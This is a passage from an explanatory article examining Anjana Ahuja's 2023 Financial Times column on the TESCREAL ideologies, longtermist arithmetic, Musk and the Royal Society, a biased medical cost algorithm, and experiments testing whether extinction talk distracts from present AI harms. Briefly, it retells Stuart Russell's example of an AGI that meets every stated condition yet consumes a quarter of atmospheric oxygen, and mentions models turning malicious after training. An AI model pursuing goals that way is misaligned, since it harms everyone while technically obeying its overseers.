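# Anjana Ahuja's critique of tech leaders' ideologies, longtermism and TESCREAL

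## The 2023 column and the seven beliefs it names

TESCREAL is an acronym for seven movements and schools of thought: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres introduced it in 2023 to name what they regard as one connected worldview among the people who build and fund advanced artificial intelligence. On 10 May of that year, the science commentator Anjana Ahuja used the term, spelled "Tescreal", in a Financial Times column, *We need to examine the beliefs of today's tech luminaries*. She argued that these beliefs help explain why some prominent people in technology prefer to discuss existential risk (the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin of humanity's prospects) rather than the damage AI systems already do.

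For her doctorate in space physics at Imperial College London, Ahuja worked on data about the Sun's magnetic field from the Ulysses probe, according to her Speakers for Schools profile. She was a feature writer and columnist at The Times, and now writes a weekly opinion piece on science, health and technology for the Financial Times. With Jeremy Farrar, then director of the Wellcome Trust, she wrote *Spike* (2021), an inside account of the Covid-19 pandemic. She is also a trustee of Sense About Science, a charity that promotes the use of evidence in policymaking, according to a biography by the influenza research group ESWI. Her recent columns have covered sinking cities, coffee varieties, daylight saving and chimpanzee reasoning. In late 2025 she told The Oxford Blue, a student newspaper, that she tries not to write about AI three weeks in a row, and that anyone writing opinion should imagine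 their worst critic and work out how to answer.

### The spring of 2023

The column came out less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when warnings about AI were arriving almost weekly. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, had called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had argued in Time for military strikes on data centres, if necessary, to delay artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is a system that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as humans.

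Ahuja's own newspaper, the Financial Times, had also run an essay in April by Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI startups, on the race towards what he called "God-like AI", a force that "could usher in the obsolescence or destruction of the human race". According to Longreads, which recommended the essay, Hogarth wanted the companies to put more money into alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), compete less and be open to some government oversight. The essay describes two paths to disaster, one that already hurts particular groups of people and one that could quickly affect all life on Earth. To illustrate the second, Hogarth borrowed an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which the United Nations asks an AGI to make the oceans less acidic and specifies that the by-products must be non-toxic and must not harm fish. The system devises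 a self-multiplying catalyst that meets every condition, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere.

Free Press' *Open letter to News Media and Policy Makers* (2023) appeared on 8 May, two days before Ahuja's column. In it, a group of women and non-binary people working on technology policy, who said they represented most of the world's population, objected that technology chief executives and their public relations departments had for too long defined how the media cover the threats.

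The best-known warning of that year came later, on 30 May, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Ahuja's complaint fits the statement well, though she wrote before it was published. She refers only to "repeated talk of a possible techno-apocalypse" and names neither Hogarth's essay nor the pause letter.

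Ahuja's brief column defines the seven beliefs and sketches their links to people such as Elon Musk, Peter Thiel, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. She then argues that talk of apocalypse makes these people look like humanity's guardians, makes the path to powerful AI look inevitable, and distracts from biased medical algorithms, misinformation and threats to jobs. Following her rule about the worst critic, she anticipates that some readers will dismiss Gebru's views as sour grapes, and replies that doing so would leave the motives of the people running AI unexamined.

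The 2023 column, written when the term was new, seems to be the only one in which she deals with TESCREAL directly. QOSHE's *Anjana Ahuja*, an aggregator's list of her work, has 47 headlines from January 2025 to February 2026. Three mention AI or ChatGPT, including one from September 2025 on models that turn malicious after training, but none mentions TESCREAL. The headlines on her Financial Times author page going back to October 2024 don't mention it either. Searches for the rest of 2023, earlier in 2024 and the months since February 2026 found no second column, but one may exist because there was no complete list to check for those periods.

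### Gebru, Torres and the draft paper

Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics work until late 2020. Ahuja writes that Google sacked her after she raised concerns about the energy use and social harms of large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Google has maintained that she resigned. Torres was a doctoral student in philosophy at Leibniz University Hannover and has since completed a thesis on the history of ideas about human extinction.

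When Ahuja wrote her column, their paper was an early draft, not yet submitted to a journal. *First Monday* published it in April 2024. Ahuja quotes from the draft and from an email Torres sent her. She quotes nobody who belongs to any of the seven movements, and her one-line definitions of them are in her own words.

Torres gave a fuller public explanation a month later, in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. Torres had proposed the acronym to avoid repeating seven long words, and its letters roughly follow the order in which the movements appeared over three and a half decades. The essay first defines a "TESCREAList" as someone who "endorses most or all of this bundle", but later as anyone "linked to more than one of these ideologies". The second definition is much easier to meet, and Torres gives Musk, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam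 Altman, as examples of it. Ahuja doesn't use the noun and writes more loosely of philosophies "favoured by" many of AI's wealthiest supporters.

### From transhumanism to effective altruism

Ahuja defines transhumanism as advocating the technological and biological enhancement of humans, which its adherents would probably accept. *The Transhumanist Declaration* (2009), from the movement's main organisation, Humanity+, looks forward to overcoming "aging, cognitive shortcomings, involuntary suffering, and our confinement to planet Earth". Bostrom was among those who worked on it. The last item makes space settlement part of transhumanism from the start, which gives some support to the idea that the seven beliefs overlap. Torres is far more hostile, and in Truthdig calls transhumanism the backbone of the whole bundle and a form of eugenics that aims to create a superior race of "posthumans".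 Ahuja's definition does not mention eugenics, but she quotes the draft's comparison between the builders of AGI and twentieth-century eugenicists.

Ahuja's summary of extropianism is too narrow. She presents it as a belief that science and technology will bring about an indefinite lifespan. The movement's founder, Max More, built it around "extropy", a metaphorical opposite of entropy, and wrote in Humanity+'s *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* that the goal "was not to specify particular beliefs, technologies, or policies". He listed values instead, including perpetual progress, self-transformation, practical optimism and an open society. The text, reproduced in The Rational Argumentator's *Principles of Extropy*, does mention long life under perpetual progress, which includes "an open-ended lifespan" alongside greater wisdom and freedom from biological and political constraints. Ahuja treats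 this one aspiration as the whole creed and turns it into a prediction. Extropianism is also the least current of the seven beliefs. Torres concedes that it is mostly defunct, but keeps its letter in the acronym because it helped form the bundle and has a continuing legacy.

Her account of singularitarianism errs in the other direction. She defines it as the idea that an artificial superintelligence will eventually surpass human intelligence, but many people expect that without sharing any of the bundle's other beliefs, and some of them dread it. Torres explains the Singularity as the moment when technological development outruns human comprehension, perhaps because self-improving AI sets off an "intelligence explosion". Singularitarians expect that moment to play a central part in bringing about a future of abundance. Kurzweil goes further, and writes of the universe's "dumb" matter turning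 into "exquisitely sublime forms of intelligence". Ahuja's definition includes the forecast but omits the hope that makes singularitarianism an ideology.

Cosmism here means a modern doctrine, not the Russian philosophical movement of the late nineteenth century, whose followers also dreamed of abolishing death and travelling to the stars. Ahuja's phrase, "a manifesto for curing death and spreading outwards into the cosmos", fits both. The manifesto Torres has in mind is by Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who also helped to popularise the term AGI. Goertzel predicts that "humans will merge with technology", build sentient AI and learn to upload minds to computers. Those "who choose to leave biology behind" could then live indefinitely, many of them in virtual worlds. Ahuja leaves out the merger with machines, which is odd because it is the part of cosmism most closely related to AI.

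The "rationalism" in the acronym refers to a community that grew up around LessWrong, a website Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Ahuja defines it more broadly, as the conviction that reason should be humanity's supreme guiding principle, which could also describe much of the Enlightenment. Members of the community think that people, themselves included, reason badly in predictable ways, so they study probability theory and the psychology of bias to form more accurate beliefs and get better at achieving their aims. Torres points to their tendency to follow calculations to strange conclusions. Yudkowsky once argued that it would be better for one person to suffer fifty years of torture than for a sufficiently vast number of people each to get an eyelash in the eye, because a tiny discomfort multiplied by enough people outweighs any one person's agony. Philosophers have long disputed whether harms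 can be added up across people in this way, and the same question arises with longtermism.

Ahuja describes effective altruism much as the movement describes itself. She calls it a social movement that calculates how to benefit others as much as possible. The Centre for Effective Altruism speaks of finding the best ways to help others and putting them into practice, and claims tens of thousands of participants in more than 70 countries, according to *Defective Altruism* (2022), a Current Affairs article critical of the movement. Ahuja's word "calculates" puts more emphasis on the method, which critics dislike and which does produce surprising advice. Torres gives the example of advising someone to work at a trading firm instead of an environmental nonprofit because the extra salary, given away, would do more good. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, took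 a trading job after a conversation with William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders.

### Longtermism

Of Ahuja's definitions, the one of longtermism differs most from its adherents' own. She calls longtermism "a radical form of utilitarianism" and says it holds that we have moral responsibilities to people who do not yet exist, "even at the expense of those who currently do". Utilitarianism is the doctrine that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing overall.

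In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill defines longtermism as the view that positively influencing the long-term future is *a* key moral priority of our time. The case for it has three premises: future people matter morally as much as people alive today, there may be enormous numbers of them, and what we do now can make their lives better or worse. These premises don't require anyone living to make a sacrifice. They also don't depend on utilitarianism, since a person who believes in duties of justice between generations could accept all three.

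MacAskill distinguishes this from strong longtermism, on which the far future is *the* key priority, and Ahuja's clause is much easier to defend when applied to that view. Torres cites Bostrom's estimate that the future could contain at least 10^58 digital people, living in simulated worlds. Suppose a project lowers the probability of extinction by one part in 10^40. The expected gain is 10^58 × 10^-40 = 10^18 lives, which is more than a hundred million times the number of people now alive. Torres compares Bostrom's figure with the 1.3 billion people in multidimensional poverty. If one ranks projects by expected lives alone, almost any reduction in extinction risk outranks any relief of poverty, however certain the relief.

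A longtermist can reject this conclusion by denying that such tiny probabilities should govern decisions, or that anyone could estimate them. They can also deny that it is a loss when a possible person never comes to exist, which removes most of the 10^58 lives from the sum. But someone who accepts the multiplication and the value of those extra lives will find the conclusion hard to reject.

Ahuja includes neglecting or harming people alive today in her definition of longtermism. Torres is more careful, writing that the longtermist line of reasoning "straightforwardly implies" this, which makes it a consequence that a critic has to argue for. Crary (2023), in an essay published a month before the column, likewise criticizes what the movement does, charging that longtermism "diverts attention from current misery" and leaves harmful economic structures unexamined. A reader who met longtermism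 only in Ahuja's column would not learn that MacAskill states the view without this consequence.

Part of her argument also depends on her wording. If longtermism by definition includes disregard for the living, then showing that a technology leader has longtermist sympathies also shows that this leader cares less about biased algorithms or lost jobs. Under MacAskill's definition, that disregard would need separate evidence.

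## The claim that a shared worldview drives the builders of AI

Ahuja argues that the people who fund and build AI look forward to a posthuman future, and that this shapes what they build and what they fear. In *We need to examine the beliefs of today's tech luminaries*, she makes the mild claim that technology's leading figures "certainly overlap in their interests". She also makes the bolder claim that they form a "fraternity" which is "ultimately committed to nurturing AI for a posthuman future" and so may care little about the injustices AI causes now. Press cuttings are enough to show overlapping interests, but showing a common commitment requires knowing what these people believe and whether the belief moved them more than money or rivalry did.

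### The people and institutions she names

Ahuja's evidence is strongest for Elon Musk. She mentions his wish to colonise Mars, his sympathy for longtermism, his brain-implant company Neuralink and his investment in OpenAI. Kessler (2024), in *Longtermism, Big Tech, and the Rebalancing of Historical Time*, quotes Musk calling MacAskill's longtermist book *What We Owe the Future* "a close match" to his own philosophy. In a 2020 interview, Musk said that life's long-term survival depended on becoming a "multi-planet species", and he imagined people evolving into an "A.I. symbiosis thing". The symbiosis remark is better evidence of a link between Neuralink and transhumanism than the company's existence, since brain implants can also be medical devices for paralysed people.

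Musk's actions on AI are harder to trace to a philosophy. International Business Times UK's *'Humans Won't Be in Charge in 10 Years'* (2026) reports that he accepts a 20% chance that AI annihilates humanity. A month later, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk's Tortured AI Logic Stuns Critics* (2026), he warned employees of the coding company Cursor that AI was uncontrollable and urged SpaceX to catch up with its rivals.

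Gebru has a simpler explanation for this pattern. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public discussion with Torres in 2023, she said that Musk predicts an apocalypse whenever someone else controls the leading company. He did it after Google bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014, and again when Microsoft was investing heavily in OpenAI. She said he announced his own company, xAI, the day after signing the pause letter of March 2023. He actually announced it in July, but he had registered it about two weeks before the letter appeared, which fits her suspicion. However, her explanation is about rivalry, which could motivate Musk even if he had no views on posthumans.

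Ahuja's evidence about Peter Thiel, the co-founder of PayPal, is mostly his investments in anti-ageing technologies, a competitor of Neuralink, and OpenAI. An investor might back all of these for profit, or from a wish to live longer. Thiel's plan to be frozen after death is better evidence of his beliefs, and he has since been more explicit. Midlane, in *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite*, a 2025 interview with Torres for the magazine Tribune, notes that Thiel had talked openly about his transhumanism to the New York Times and demurred when asked whether the human race should endure. He is therefore a good example of a transhumanist, though a poor example of someone preoccupied with preventing extinction.

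Ray Kurzweil has set out his beliefs in books, so they don't have to be inferred. Ahuja connects him to the building of AI through his job at Google, but she gives no evidence that he set the company's direction. He also looks forward to the Singularity, so he is a poor example of her point about wanting the public to worry.

Nick Bostrom is the clearest longtermist of the four. Ahuja also cites institutional links. Bostrom directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Musk helped to fund and which worked closely with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Torres told the Truthdig audience that the two organisations had shared offices for years. Kessler records a $10 million gift from Musk to Bostrom's institute in 2015, but the money went to the Future of Life Institute, which divided much of it among dozens of research projects, including one of Bostrom's. Oxford closed the Future of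 Humanity Institute in April 2024, after a freeze on hiring and fundraising that began in 2020, so Ahuja's present-tense description of it is out of date, though its influence had already reached the AI laboratories. Kessler notes that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has spoken of discussing AI's dangers with Bostrom.

None of these four men was running a leading AI laboratory when Ahuja wrote. She doesn't mention Sam Altman, Hassabis or the founders of Anthropic. She also leaves out Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company had collapsed six months earlier and whose case links belief to money more directly than any of her examples. Crary's *The toxic ideology of longtermism* reports that his Future Fund committed $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism. Gebru and Torres do discuss the people who build AI.

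### Gebru and Torres on eugenics and AGI

Their paper examines which ideologies drive the race to build AGI. Jaiswal (2025) explains in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, that the paper draws on the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting on money and organisational ties, and scholarship on the history of eugenics. These sources can establish who believed what and who paid whom, but they are less suited to showing what would have happened without the beliefs.

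The history starts with Francis Galton, the Victorian scientist who founded eugenics. His followers tried to change populations over generations by encouraging people with supposedly desirable traits to have children and preventing others from doing so. In a later wave, which Jaiswal dates to the 1990s, proponents hoped to use genetic engineering and other technologies to improve people within a single generation. Transhumanism connects the two waves. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in 1957, two years before he became president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres trace the other six movements back to transhumanism and argue that they inherited discriminatory attitudes from it. They cite a preoccupation with IQ and support for the work of Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*. Torres gave Midlane the example of Bostrom, who once listed "dysgenic pressures"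 among existential risks, meaning that less intellectually capable people might have more children than others and lower average intellectual ability.

Transhumanists usually reply that they want individuals to choose their own enhancements, whereas the old eugenicists wanted the state to decide who could breed. Torres thinks that such "liberal eugenics" would restrict freedom in practice. The movement's origins can't settle this dispute, because people often inherit an idea without its founders' prejudices. Remarks by living members are better evidence of prejudice, but they don't show that prejudice led anyone to work on AGI. Ben Goertzel, the modern cosmist, is the nearest thing to a direct link between the ideology and work on AGI. Gebru told the Truthdig audience that Goertzel wants AGI because he wants to create posthumans, but she also said that he had not been very influential in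 her part of the field.

Ahuja reports the eugenics argument without endorsing it. She says the draft compares AGI's builders to eugenicists, who in her quotation used "the language of social justice". The published abstract, reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, refers to the language of "safety" instead. It also goes beyond comparison, describing the framework behind much of the AGI project as "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition".

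She also reports Gebru and Torres's argument that nobody can properly test an all-purpose, undefined AGI for safety, and that nobody should therefore build one. By contrast, the makers of a program that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays can specify the patients and machines it is meant for, decide how many missed cases are tolerable, and measure the result. They can also tell hospitals when not to use it. AGI has no such specification. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* quotes OpenAI's definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which covers thousands of jobs without specifying the conditions for any of them. Gebru and Torres conclude that engineers should build systems with well-defined purposes.

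The argument works against anyone who offers a general guarantee of safety. Engineers can still test a general system for a particular danger, or before a particular use, and withhold it if it fails. The argument also doesn't depend on the builders' motives, because an all-purpose system would be just as hard to test if its makers had never heard of transhumanism. Yudkowsky, whom the paper criticizes, also wants development to stop.

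The founding of the laboratories gives Gebru and Torres stronger evidence than Ahuja had that a shared worldview drives the pursuit of AGI. Gebru names Musk and Thiel as early funders of DeepMind. She describes OpenAI as a panicked response to Google's purchase of DeepMind, and Anthropic as the work of people who thought OpenAI was not committed enough to effective altruism. According to Kessler, much of Anthropic's first funding came from Bankman-Fried, the Skype developer Jaan Tallinn and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. AGI was then a fringe interest, and Gebru remembers people in the field laughing at Musk's warnings. The founders had few products to sell and little respect from colleagues, so conviction is a plausible reason for why they started.

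A shared worldview is a less plausible reason for what the AI companies have done since their founding. Torres partly accepted this in 2025, telling Midlane that capitalism was "a big part of the equation" and utopian ideologies were the other half, although the companies had come into existence "almost entirely" because of the ideologies. Torres then said that longtermism gives billionaires a "superficially plausible moral excuse for what they want to do anyway". If it is an excuse, they already wanted to do these things and the philosophy isn't driving them. Founders may differ in whether they acted from conviction or found the philosophy convenient, so the paper's thesis that it drives them needs separate evidence for each one. The paper acknowledges that many people working on AGI don't hold these views.

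### How belief becomes priority

Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) contains the best-known calculation linking beliefs about the future to decisions now. Suppose that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each of whom lives for about a century. Then the number of future lives is

10^9 people × 10^9 years ÷ 10^2 years per life = 10^16 lives.

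Suppose also that some project cuts the probability of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10^-8. The expected gain is then

10^16 × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives.

So this tiny reduction in risk is worth a hundred times as much as a project certain to save a million people.

That sum counts only ordinary people on Earth. Bostrom then adds space settlement and digital minds. Kessler reports that, on those larger figures, cutting the risk by as little as 10^-20 would be worth 10^20 lives. This requires an expected future of at least 10^40 lives. The posthuman vision makes the numbers far more extreme, but preventing extinction already ranks above most other causes without it.

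People can also worry about extinction without counting future generations. If AI has a 1% chance of killing the 8 billion people now alive, the expected number of deaths is 0.01 × 8 billion, or 80 million. At Musk's estimate of 20%, it is 1.6 billion. Longtermism makes the difference when the probabilities are tiny. Bostrom's 10^-8 reduction in risk, applied only to people alive today, saves an expected 80 lives, and a modest health programme might save as many.

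A technology leader's fear of AI is therefore evidence of longtermism only if the leader thinks the danger is very unlikely and still makes it the top priority. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, an essay in Asterisk, Ozy Brennan says that hardly anyone reasons this way, since people who worry about AI generally expect it soon and think the danger is substantial. But more than ten years before the Truthdig discussion, someone back from an effective altruism conference told Gebru that AI should be the top priority even if the chance of disaster was minuscule, because there would be so many people in the future.

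Crary rejects Bostrom's kind of sum. She argues that anyone who treats lives as quantities, viewed from no particular point of view, loses sight of the just and unjust relationships that help make an action right. She thinks it is meaningless to ask whether the world improves when it contains more happy people. Her objection would rule out the appeal to 10^16 future lives. It is much weaker against the 1% case, because people can object to a 1% chance that everybody dies without adding up lives. The dispute there is about whether the chance is really that high.

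### "The TESCREAL Bungle" and the quarrel over speed

Brennan says, without naming an author, that the Financial Times has endorsed the concept of TESCREAL. This probably refers to Ahuja's column. In a June 2023 essay in Truthdig, Torres also lists the newspaper among those that had used or investigated the word.

Despite criticising the concept, Brennan thinks it helps outsiders follow arguments in Silicon Valley. Brennan compares Yudkowsky, who wants an indefinite pause in AI research, with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who believes delaying AI will cause deaths it could have prevented. Yet both assume that human minds are nothing special and that humanity's intelligent descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan says Republicans and Democrats would look similarly alike to a medieval peasant, because both take voting and free speech for granted.

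Brennan objects that Torres treats the assumptions behind a conversation as beliefs held by everyone who takes part in it. An effective altruist may be persuaded by the case for worrying about AI but have no interest in becoming posthuman. The same objection applies to Ahuja's "fraternity". Torres told Midlane that the size of the group matters less than its political, economic and social power. That is a good reason to study the ideology, but we can't infer from it whether a particular powerful person believes in it.

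Brennan also notes that the movement's large funders, such as Open Philanthropy, which Moskovitz set up with his partner Cari Tuna, support causes that help people now as well as causes aimed at the far future. This counts against the idea that longtermists have abandoned people alive today, though the far-future causes have also been well funded. Kessler puts Open Philanthropy's spending on projects it labels longtermist at $480 million.

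The quarrel between Yudkowsky's side and Andreessen's is a more serious problem for Ahuja, who uses the label to explain why some technology figures want the public to think about existential risk. Torres says the two sides disagree mainly about how likely AGI is to kill everyone. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, quotes Torres's judgement that their visions of the future are "more or less identical". But a vision that both sides share can't explain why Yudkowsky's side is afraid and Andreessen, whose Twitter profile for a while included the word "TESCREAList", is not. At most, the worldview explains why both men think so much depends on AI.

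Other people fear an AI catastrophe without sharing the vision. Gebru acknowledges that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI who now warn of catastrophe, had not belonged to the bundle. She attributes their change of mind to contact with people who did, in Bengio's case Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and in Hinton's his former student Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. She may be right about how they came to worry. But if starting to worry is enough to make someone part of the bundle, nobody could count as evidence against the theory.

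### What a motive can show

AI might be dangerous even if Ahuja is right about every motive. Someone who warns of catastrophe because he wants to own the winning company can still be correct, since his motives don't affect what the machines will do. Ahuja relies on the same principle when she defends Gebru, because she doesn't want readers to dismiss Gebru's criticisms as sour grapes just because Google sacked her. Readers shouldn't dismiss Bostrom's arguments because of who funded his institute, either.

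Motives do matter when people have to take someone's word for something. Ahuja calls AI a "corporate spectacle" whose plot very few can confidently follow, "let alone regulate". Readers therefore have reason to ask what someone making a claim about AI stands to gain, and so do governments before they let that person help write the rules. It makes sense to look for evidence from people with less at stake. Ahuja calls existential risk a "fuzzy" problem, but she never argues that it is unlikely, which she would need to do before anyone could set it aside.

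### Musk and the Royal Society

Ahuja wrote about Musk again in 2025, this time about his conduct. QOSHE lists a column of 5 March, "Elon Musk is the fox in the henhouse of science", whose summary mentions his "central role in threatening American research" and protests in the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. Musk had been a fellow since 2018 and was now leading the Trump administration's drive to cut government spending. Fortune (2025) reported that the psychologist Dorothy Bishop had resigned her fellowship in November 2024, comparing Musk to a Bond villain, and that the biologist Andrew Miller had followed in February 2025.

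More than 150 fellows of the Royal Society met in March to discuss expelling Elon Musk. The society's statement afterwards promised to do more to defend science but did not specifically mention the motion to expel him, according to Times Higher Education's *Elon Musk survives Royal Society expulsion bid*. Hinton, whose fear of AI Gebru attributes to the TESCREAL bundle, sided with the bundle's critics on this question, calling that week for Musk's expulsion because of the damage he said Musk was doing to scientific institutions in America.

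The Royal Society's council considered Musk again on 1 October, after he had spoken at the "Unite the Kingdom" rally in London. The society's president, Adrian Smith, said in a statement (Royal Society, 2025) that it would criticise fellows who acted against the values of tolerance and courtesy, but would not police their political opinions or discipline them for their views. The society had earlier declined to act over Musk's part in the American cuts, according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society will not expel Musk over anti-immigration comments*. A week after the council's discussion, Ahuja published *The Royal Society should be protecting science, not Musk* (2025) in the Financial Times, with a summary warning that the society risked "becoming a bystander as reason and rationality come under attack".

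In 2023 Ahuja had to infer Musk's priorities from his companies, his investments and a few sympathetic remarks. The spending cuts and the rally speech were public acts, which readers could judge without knowing his views on posthumans or the far future. The society's position did not change. In January 2026 its new president, Paul Nurse, defended the lack of action in interviews with the Guardian and Ahuja's newspaper, to the dismay of a critic at Occam's Typewriter (2026), a science blogging site.

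## The claim that talk of extinction hides present harms

Near the end of *We need to examine the beliefs of today's tech luminaries*, Ahuja says that technology leaders' talk of apocalypse makes them look like humanity's guardians, makes AI's path look inevitable and distracts from present harms. The column gives examples of these harms but no evidence that such talk has any of these effects.

All three are claims about cause and effect, and any one of them could be true without the others. The guardian claim is that warning of disaster makes people trust technology leaders more, or give them more say over the rules. The inevitability claim is that the warnings convince people that nobody can stop or redirect AI. The distraction claim is that present harms would get more attention, money or legislation if people talked less about extinction. Showing that governments neglect these harms doesn't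 prove this, because they might have neglected them anyway.

### The medical algorithm

Ahuja's most specific example is that algorithms using biased data "are deprioritising black patients for certain medical procedures". She doesn't name a study, but she probably had in mind *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). She credits the sociologist Ruha Benjamin, who wrote the commentary that *Science* ran alongside it.

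American hospitals used the algorithm to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. It turned each patient's insurance claims from the previous year into a risk score. The hospital in the study automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. By industry estimates, health systems applied tools of this type to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

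Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with the medical records of 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. At the threshold for automatic selection, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. A black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score.

The algorithm was biased, even though it did not use race, because of what its designers had trained it to predict. They wanted to find the patients who needed the most care, but they used the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for need. Sick people do generally cost more. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than white patients. The paper suggests several reasons, including difficulty getting transport or time off work, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by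 doctors. As a result, the algorithm underestimated the needs of patients who had received too little care.

This was hard to notice because the algorithm accurately predicted cost, its official target. At the median score, black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. To measure the effect on patients, the researchers ran a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

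Ahuja's summary is slightly off. The patients missed out on a programme of extra care rather than particular procedures. The main fault was the choice of cost as the target rather than inaccurate data, which made the problem easier to fix. After the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Replacing cost with an index that combined health and cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers then began working unpaid with the manufacturer to improve a later version. It is unclear whether hospitals ever received an improved version.

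A set of equations for estimating kidney function is a closer match for her phrase "medical procedures". According to *Artificial intelligence and digital health equity*, a 2026 review, the equations' adjustment for race made black patients' kidneys look healthier than they were and contributed to delays in joining transplant waiting lists. The equations are simple formulas, though, and hardly count as AI. The American transplant network banned them in 2022.

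Researchers have since made such biases easier to detect and correct. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a method tested on the same problem, the use of cost as a stand-in for need, with the records of only 1,024 patients. In *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment*, Reitsma, McGuire and Rose (2025) tested payment formulas on data from 4.4 million people and met fair spending targets for minority groups without reducing overall accuracy.

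But many developers and hospitals don't look. The 2026 review cites a survey that found only five of 84 studies of surgical decision tools reported any analysis of equity. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes a model for detecting sepsis that hundreds of American hospitals adopted before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms.

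So Ahuja is right that AI was already harming people, but these cases are weaker evidence that talk of extinction hid the harm. The cost-predicting algorithm was scoring patients years before ChatGPT, when few people outside a small circle were discussing AI and extinction. Its harm went unnoticed because the algorithm was proprietary and passed the obvious test.

### What the public worries about

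Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about extinction makes people less worried about AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, another read five about immediate harms and a third read five about AI's benefits, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten these texts from real news stories in the style of the New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how much they would matter.

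The extinction headlines did make people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their effect on ratings of immediate harms was less consistent:

| Rating of immediate harms | February (3,000 people) | May (3,000 people) | June (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
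| Impact if they occur (1 to 10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

After Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the many hypotheses they were testing, only the 0.18 increase in February was statistically significant. In that experiment, reading about extinction made people slightly *more* inclined to think AI could cause immediate harm. The 0.42 fall in May, which Ahuja would predict, narrowly missed significance, with an adjusted P value of 0.051. It did not recur in the larger June experiment. Participants in that experiment rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

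The paper found no "consistent evidence" of distraction, which is a little weaker than its title. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* overstates the paper's finding when it cites the study as showing that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

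One reason for caution is that participants saw five headlines in one sitting, whereas Ahuja objects to talk repeated over months. Participants also rated dangers rather than choosing between them. Someone can give both extinction and biased algorithms eight out of ten, but newspapers have limited space on their front pages and ministers have limited time.

Even so, the experiments are evidence against part of what Ahuja wrote. She says that some technology figures want "the public gaze" fixed on the future, but if they do, talk of extinction seems a poor way to achieve it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that messages about extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't easily relate the danger to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern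 rose more when the subject was jobs, relationships or mental health.

### Money, research and laws

Institutions could neglect present harms even if the public doesn't. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of research, accepts that the experiments weigh against a simple distraction effect in individuals, but says they don't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented social and environmental harms.

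*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument's premises. Talk of existential risk supposedly increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they call for self-regulation, helps companies steer public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet. If all this happens, the argument goes, the talk distracts from present harms.

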